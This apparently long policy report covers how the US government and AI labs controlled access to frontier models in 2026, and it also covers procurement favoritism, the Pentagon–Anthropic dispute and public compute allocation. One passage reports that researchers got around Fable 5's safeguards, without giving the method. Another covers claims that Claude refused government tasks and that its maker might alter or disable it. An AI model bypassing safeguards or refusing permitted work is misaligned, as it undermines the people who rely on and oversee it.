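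Anthropic chooses which defenders join Project Glasswing, and in June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Partners also have to meet security requirements. These criteria fit the program's purpose, but Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* pointed out, so outsiders can't check how it applied them.

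Anthropic also had commercial reasons to favor some of the launch partners. Amazon is its main cloud backer, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer its models through their cloud services. But these companies run software that much of the world depends on, so they would probably have qualified under a neutral test too.

The partners and later participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits. If only the first 50 or so had used them, that would average at most about $2 million each, which is very little money for Apple. The head start is probably worth more, especially to a security company whose rivals don't have the model.

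Glasswing's early rules could also have hurt smaller organizations by limiting what partners could tell outsiders about the flaws they found. Quartz (2026) reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic in May that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks, and that the company loosened the rules.

Through its Daybreak program, OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

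A lab that favors its best customers is not committing political favoritism, because no official is handing out a public benefit. The lab also has no duty to treat applicants equally or explain a refusal. A refused applicant's main protection is that it can try another lab. That protection disappears if the same officials approve every lab's customer list, though officials, unlike a company's sales team, answer to Congress.

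### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign a stronger version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

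The signed order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process:

1. The government tests a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else.
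3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners for early access.

The order gave officials until August 1 to work out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model. The order also gave no criteria for trusted partners beyond the general aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a mandatory license for releasing an AI model, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one by other means.

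### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get an export license before sharing either model with any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

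The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the same law that governs chip licenses. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the letter cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies. The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred the legal basis and suggested a different provision, on weapons of mass destruction. BIS fairly often sends chip exporters private letters requiring a license for particular buyers, but this letter was new in applying to an AI model and to every foreigner in the world.

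The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had a product to defend, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research.

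If they were right, the government treated similar products differently. Just Security said it was unclear why Anthropic had been singled out, and noted speculation that it was because the Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Another, more innocent explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards were restraining a stronger model, so officials could reasonably worry more about a way around them than about a weaker model producing the same output. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible, InfoQ (2026) reported.

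On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so restoring it first makes sense only because its users had been vetted. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

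Anthropic's announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), described a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and a significant amount of compute. It presented these as its own commitments, building on earlier cooperation. Without the correspondence, outsiders can't tell whether officials demanded any of them.

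After the order requiring a license was lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have Mythos 5. The company may have wanted their advice, but it also knew that Commerce could send another letter reimposing the controls.

### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI never received a comparable order. At the administration's request, it limited the June 26 release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers, whom it did not name at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved them one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is less specific. It describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared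 with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list.

OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them permanent. It argued that such a process denies the best tools to people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company had an obvious interest in selling to more customers, but its point about defenders is serious, because a hospital or small software company outside the approved group has to wait while better-connected organizations fix their systems.

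Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working on a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Sacks, a Trump ally, also objected, warning that departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy would put the United States at risk in the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

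OpenAI began the general release on July 9, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had evaluated the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI addressed them. Technical testing can justify delaying a release, but it doesn't explain why these 20 customers got access first.

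### Gold Eagle and the White House denial

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would find and fix software flaws. The June order that called for the clearinghouse had not given it any role in choosing customers. But CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that under Gold Eagle the White House would decide which companies could use new models. One anonymous source said future releases through programs like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of each partner.

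A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies took part in meetings and testing by choice, and that they alone decided when to release a model and how widely.

That accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened that month. Commerce had forced one company to withdraw two models, and Lutnick had publicly used the word "approve". The description could still have been true of Gold Eagle itself, since the opposing account relied on unnamed sources describing plans. Even without a formal veto, a developer that has seen a competitor's model taken offline has good reason to accept an official's suggestions about its customer list.

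Developers also had a financial reason to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI were exploring stock market listings, and a blocked product would be costly while they were trying to attract investors. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the government had created a licensing regime, even though its own order disclaimed one.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary review framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On August 4 it met staff from leading technology companies to go over the rules. Three people familiar with the rules told Politico that they would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

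The White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these discussions, according to Semafor reporting summarized in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. The groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs while everyone else has to guess at the rules.

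The exemption for open models weakens that argument a little, because many of the excluded developers would not have to go through the review. The secrecy is a bigger problem for small companies building closed models, because they may have to design their tests and plan their releases without knowing what reviewers want. Customers hoping for early access face similar uncertainty.

The government has sound reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published hacking benchmark could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Revealing that electricity companies qualify, or that applicants need a security team of a certain standard, would not help attackers.

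By September companies badly wanted trusted-partner status, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but they did not know how to get it. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found there were still no established criteria. It also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

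A refused customer would have had little recourse at any point in 2026.

| Decision | Legal power | Public criteria | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, from April | None needed; a company chose its customers | A general description | Nobody, but applicants could try another lab |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act | None | Anthropic, in court on narrow grounds |
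| GPT-5.6 Sol customers, June 26 | None known; an official request | None | Nobody |
| Trusted partners under the June order | Executive order; voluntary for developers | Broad aims only | Nobody under the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

The directive was the harshest of these steps and had the clearest legal basis. Anthropic could at least have argued in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A company left off the Sol list would have had no published decision to challenge and might not have known whether OpenAI or the government had refused it.

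### How access works now

Anthropic has since made access to its strongest models more open to applicants. In August the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use abilities that it blocks for ordinary users. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

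On October 6 Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. The program is available on all paid Claude plans and through cloud providers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

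An application process is easier to check for favoritism than a list of invited partners, because it creates a record of who applied and who was refused. But Anthropic holds that record, and its October announcement does not mention whether officials can veto an applicant.

### Allies and foreign companies

Before the June directive, Anthropic had been giving foreign organizations more access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access to Mythos Preview in the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The directive blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals, with no exception for allies, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

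Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, but Mythos 5 went only to American organizations at first. That day, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU still hoped to get Mythos through Glasswing and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. His statement may be consistent with the earlier report about ENISA, because new Glasswing members had to pass security checks before they could use the model.

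Voters can judge a policy that favors domestic users, and one argument for it is security, since American officials can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones. But officials can also use exceptions to bargain with other governments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described model access as part of a transactional approach to alliances, just after the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Regnier said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation" in its planned technology talks with Washington.

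The United Arab Emirates, which had won unusually generous terms for buying chips, also wanted a say. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process rather than have controls imposed on them. There is no sign that the UAE received Mythos before Britain or Germany. If it had, critics would have had reason to ask whether its business ties to the president's family had helped again.

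### A secret list is not proof

No published evidence shows that officials chose a customer for political reasons, though critics have shown that the process could hide such a choice.

Even the names of the 20 Sol customers would prove little about favoritism. Suppose 12 of them had donated to the president's party. If 60 of the 100 companies that wanted access had donated, donors would make up 60% of both groups. As with chip licenses, an investigator would also need to know which companies were refused and any reasons officials recorded. If OpenAI drew up the list and officials only crossed out a few names, those deletions would be the most useful evidence.

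The treatment of the two developers is a better comparison, because much of it is public. Anthropic, which had a worse relationship with the administration than OpenAI did, received a legal order after it released Fable 5, and the model was unavailable to everyone for 19 days. OpenAI received a request before its release, and its general release came 13 days after the limited one. This difference is consistent with officials punishing a critic, but they had a specific report about Fable 5 and could not ask Anthropic to stagger a release that had already happened. Simply rewarding the friendlier company would also not explain why they restricted OpenAI.

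The government may soon have a financial reason to favor some developers. Trump has suggested that the government own stakes in leading AI companies. Altman confirmed on July 9 that talks about a possible stake in OpenAI were continuing, the same day that OpenAI released Sol to everyone with the administration's approval. If a deal goes ahead, the government will own part of a company whose models and customers it reviews.

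## Does government buying reward allies and punish critics?

Governments also buy AI for their own use, and a company that loses a contract usually has more ways to complain than a company left off a list of trusted partners. Armies have bought costly equipment from a few suppliers for generations, and after repeated scandals legislators added purchasing rules, record-keeping requirements and appeals. These safeguards catch some kinds of favoritism much better than others.

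### How the Pentagon chooses a supplier

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes competitive bidding the default for US government purchases. An agency announces what it needs and how it will weigh price against quality. Companies bid, a panel of officials scores the bids, and one official picks the winner and records the reasons. The main protection for bidders is that officials must use the criteria they announced.

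A sole-source award goes to one company without competition. The law allows this in seven situations, such as when the need is urgent or only one company can do the work. Officials generally have to justify the award in writing and publish the justification. An official who favors one company can still describe the need so narrowly that only its product fits, which makes the justification accurate.

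Other transaction agreements are faster than ordinary contracts because most procurement rules don't apply to them. Congress allowed the Defense Department to use them for research and prototypes, partly to attract technology companies that disliked the paperwork of ordinary contracts. If the department chose a company competitively for a prototype and the prototype works, it can give that company the production work, which can be much larger, without another competition. In June 2025 the department gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, though it committed only about $2 million at the start. Anthropic, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling the next month.

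A losing bidder can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest normally stops work on the contract in the meantime. In fiscal 2024, GAO upheld 61 protests, 16% of those it ruled on. Protesters got some relief in about half of all cases, mostly because the agency agreed to fix something before GAO ruled.

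Protests offer less protection when an agency uses an other transaction agreement. GAO generally won't review the choice of winner, only whether the agency was entitled to use that type of agreement. Oracle won a protest on that ground in 2018, when GAO found that the Army had not met the conditions for giving the cloud company REAN a production agreement without competition.

### The Boeing tanker case

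In 2002 Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's most senior buying officials, negotiated a deal worth more than $20 billion to lease 100 Boeing refueling aircraft. During the negotiations she privately talked to Boeing's chief financial officer about working for the company, and she joined it in January 2003 on a salary of $250,000. Boeing fired both her and the chief financial officer that November.

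Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004. She first insisted that the job talks had not affected her decisions, but after failing a lie detector test she admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted favoring the company in earlier decisions, after it hired her daughter and her daughter's fiancé at her request. She went to prison for nine months, and Boeing later paid $615 million to settle the government's claims.

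Her reward was personal rather than political, but the case shows that ordinary safeguards can miss favoritism. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems lost a $4 billion aircraft upgrade to Boeing in 2001, but the paperwork alone did not give them enough reason to suspect her. They protested only after she confessed, and GAO upheld their complaint.

Fixing the damage took years. Congress stopped the lease, and the Air Force held a new competition, which Northrop Grumman and its European partner won in 2008. Boeing protested, GAO found significant errors in the evaluation, and Boeing won the next competition in 2011. Protests can correct mistakes, but they also delay equipment that the military needs.

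### Political connections and contract awards

In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013) classed the boards of S&P 500 companies as connected to Republicans or Democrats based on directors' former political posts. After Republicans took both chambers of Congress in November 1994, companies with Republican connections gained significantly more federal contract money, while those with Democratic connections lost some. These results held when the researchers adjusted for industry and other company characteristics.

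Companies tied to a party don't get worse at building radar when that party loses an election. As in the tariff-exemption study, their losses are also hard to explain by better access to information. But the new majority may have wanted to buy different things. Industry categories only partly account for that, since a shipbuilder and a missile maker can both count as defense companies.

Favoritism can also come after a contract is awarded. In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin (2021) studied contracts when local politicians suddenly died or resigned, which cut companies' connections at times the companies had not chosen. They found that connected companies bid low and later renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their favor.

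Suppose a politically connected company wins a contract by bidding $90 million against a rival's $100 million, and the government later adds $20 million to the contract. The government pays $110 million for work the rival might have done for $100 million, yet the tender looks fair. Contracts often need to change for good reasons, but those reasons shouldn't depend on whether a particular politician is still in office.

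*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2023) studies a 2011 reform in Hungary that let public agencies skip open auctions for contracts below a certain expected value. Many agencies set their estimates just under the limit. Szucs used the timing of the reform to separate the effect of discretion from this maneuvering, and found that discretion raised prices and led agencies to choose less productive contractors. An earlier version estimated that the limit shifted about 2% of total contract value from taxpayers to firms. It also estimated that the best limit would be about a third as high, so some discretion on small contracts was still worthwhile.

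### When discretion did no harm

Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, took a more favorable view of buyers' discretion in Italy. Public works above €300,000 had to go to open auction, while below that value buyers could more easily choose whom to invite. They compared projects just above and just below the limit, which should otherwise have been similar. With more discretion, the same firms won more often, but observable results got no worse and may have improved, even after accounting for local corruption.

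A builder may win repeat contracts because of favoritism or because it finished the last job on time. The Italian study tests whether the public got worse value, which can miss favoritism toward a connected firm that does good work. Such favoritism is still unfair to an equally good firm without connections.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best and colleagues report an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab province, Pakistan. They gave some of the officers more authority and reduced the control of the government accountants who approved their purchases. These officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, and the savings were larger where the accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year.

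The officers in Punjab were buying simple items such as paper and pens, so their prices were easy to compare. Prices and quality are much harder to compare for frontier models, which only a few companies sell. The Pakistani result is still a warning to reformers, because an additional approver can also abuse power or be slow.

### JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract

In 2018 the Defense Department invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years for one company to provide cloud computing for the military. The first accusations were of favoritism toward Amazon, then the leading cloud provider. Oracle complained that the requirements suited Amazon and that people with ties to the company had worked on the project. The Government Accountability Office rejected Oracle's protest, and the courts later accepted the department's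 conclusion that conflicts of interest had not tainted the procurement.

Later events raised the opposite suspicion, that the process was biased against Amazon. In July 2019 President Trump said he had heard complaints about the contract from Amazon's competitors and would look into it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post, whose coverage Trump often attacked. The new defense secretary, Mark Esper, reviewed the program, then withdrew from decisions about it because his son worked for IBM, one of the original bidders. On October 25 the department chose Microsoft.

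Amazon sued a month later. It listed several errors in the evaluation and argued that Trump's hostility to Bezos explained them. Its evidence included a book by Guy Snodgrass, who had worked for former Defense Secretary Jim Mattis. Snodgrass wrote that Trump had called Mattis in 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of the contract, and that Mattis had told his staff they would not do it. Microsoft said it had made a better offer and that Amazon had bid too high.

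The Defense Department's inspector general published a report on the award in April 2020. The officials who scored the bids said nobody had pressured them, and the inspector general found no evidence that their superiors had. But the White House claimed a privilege over presidential communications, and the department's lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about their contact with the White House. As a result, the inspector general could not determine the full extent of those contacts.

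The evaluators' testimony is good evidence against the simplest version of Amazon's claim, that someone ordered them to mark Amazon down. But they had read the news and knew which result the president would dislike. An investigation would find it very hard to detect whether that knowledge influenced them, even if every witness answered its questions.

The lawsuit never settled whether presidential interference had affected the JEDI award. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract, finding that Amazon was likely to prove that the department had misjudged part of Microsoft's price proposal. The department reconsidered the bids and chose Microsoft again. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the interference claim, a ruling that could have led to sworn testimony from senior officials. The department canceled JEDI that July, saying its needs had changed.

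In December 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the successor contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which is worth up to $9 billion. They compete for individual orders under it, so a president who dislikes one supplier can no longer shut it out of all the work by influencing a single award. However, the military got this contract about four years after it first invited bids. Officials can also still show favoritism in individual orders, which attract much less attention than a $10 billion decision.

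### Nearly free chatbots and "woke AI"

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals that other federal agencies can use, announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched the price, Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months.

At these prices, the government has little room to overpay. The companies hoped to charge agencies normal prices later, once employees had built their work around a product. US procurement rules define a version of this, called "buying-in", as bidding below cost and expecting to recover the money through later changes or follow-on contracts. The strategy resembles the pattern that Brogaard, Denes and Duchin found, but it requires no political connections, only enough money to give the product away, which smaller AI companies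 may not have.

The range of suppliers is evidence against political selection at this stage. Anthropic got a deal even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly criticized the administration's AI policy. The best evidence of political involvement concerns xAI. After its chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, GSA left xAI out of its first announcements. Wired reported in August that a senior GSA official, citing the White House, had then told staff by email to put Grok back on the government's purchasing list as soon as possible.

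Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections, so the email deserves suspicion. But Trump and Musk had fallen out in June, and xAI's main rivals were already on the list. The White House may have been doing an ally a favor, or it may have wanted all the leading models to be available. Records of how GSA treated other companies whose products had caused problems would help explain its decision.

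In July 2025, Trump also signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of unacceptable ideology. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

A government can reasonably refuse to buy a model that distorts facts, and the order allows companies to comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. It also does not apply to private customers. But "ideological neutrality" is much harder to measure than price or speed, and the order takes a side in one of the disputes it covers. An official who wanted to exclude a company for its politics could find an example of bias in almost any model's output.

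### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, a supplier it had praised. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could select and attack targets itself.

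In the fall of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's AI contracts, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic.

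Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to change suppliers. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and barred every company doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal designations followed on March 3, under two different laws.

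Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury, the State Department and the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac moved to end their use of Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent Anthropic orders to stop work.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The department argues that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should decide how the military fights. A commander who depends on Claude needs to know that it will work, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo warning that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation.

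Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the two restrictions. Separately, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. The department took the question as a sign that the company might try to interfere in future.

The D.C. Circuit accepted much of this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It concluded that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk.

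Lin examined similar evidence and found it much weaker. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department he did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not reach or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The government then changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users can't inspect, which left trust in the company as the only difference.

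### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic sued on March 9, alleging that the government was punishing it for its public views. Much of the evidence came from officials. Posts by Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result, and it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown.

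The government's other actions fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Officials who expect a company to sabotage its product have little reason to force it to supply the military. On March 4, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos.

In response to the claim about speech, the department points out that Anthropic and Amodei had long advocated for AI safety, and that the government acted only after the company refused to remove its restrictions. Lin thought the government acted because the refusal was public, since the private negotiations had been polite and the department had never mentioned a supply-chain risk before newspapers reported the dispute.

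The two courts disagreed on this point, though they were reviewing designations under different laws.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, covering national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Whose sabotage creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
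| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the penalties | A prompt chance afterward was enough |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |

The wording matters because an American supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The judges disagreed about motive because they interpreted much the same events differently, not because of the wording.

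Politics may also have affected the courts. President Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, while Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was appointed by George H. W. Bush. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

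The evidence of punishment is strongest for the measures that reached beyond the military. The dispute over autonomous weapons could justify the Pentagon's dropping Claude, but it cannot explain why a housing regulator had to drop it too, or why a company that sold boots to the army should stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another. The Pentagon instead used a law that Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called rarely used.

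The government has since retreated from part of Hegseth's announcement. Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military. They said the Section 3252 designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

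### Where the litigation stands

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and granted Anthropic a permanent injunction against them in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The court wrote in its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of the department's terms. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military purchases during a war.

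The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If both courts' decisions stand, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's order and Hegseth cannot enforce the wider boycott.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes any American business to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored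 the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Who got the work?

OpenAI was the most visible winner. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater" and wrote that the government disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025.

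The evidence of patronage is thin, though the donation and the speed of the deal make the suspicion reasonable. OpenAI already had a Pentagon agreement from the previous June, and a military about to lose one supplier would naturally turn to another. Michael was also still trying to reach a deal with Anthropic several days after OpenAI's announcement, which would be odd if officials had started the dispute to clear the way for a donor.

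Other companies also gained. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The March injunction prevented most of that loss. The government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet ended.

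Nobody has published a full account of where the displaced work went. Federal spending records could show which suppliers gained orders after February 27 and whether they had to compete for them. But much of the shift may not appear in those records, because agencies often get Claude through cloud companies and contractors, which can replace it with another model without a new federal contract.

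## How fairly is publicly funded compute shared out?

Scientists, not officials, judge many applications for public compute, so a politician would find it hard to arrange a high score for a friend. The politician could more easily change who may apply, reserve part of a machine for the government's priorities, or choose where to build it.

The amounts of publicly funded compute are modest by industry standards. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the British technology ministry DSIT, predicted that public machines would provide only a small share of the country's compute. But free computing time can determine whether a university lab or startup can carry out a project.

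### One application in Britain

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free time on publicly funded supercomputers. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. If every chip ran all year, the machine would supply

5,448 × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours.

In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, offered up to 8 million of those hours to researchers and companies under its *AI open access call*. Suppose a small company that uses AI to design battery materials asks for 500,000 hours.

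UKRI first checks that the company is eligible and that its project fits a priority field, such as materials science, fusion energy or medical research. The company also has to pay part of the cost itself, because in industrial research free compute can make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs. If the 500,000 hours are worth £1 million (an invented figure), the project must cost at least £1 million ÷ 0.7 ≈ £1.43 million, so the company has to pay about £430,000. Universities are exempt from this rule.

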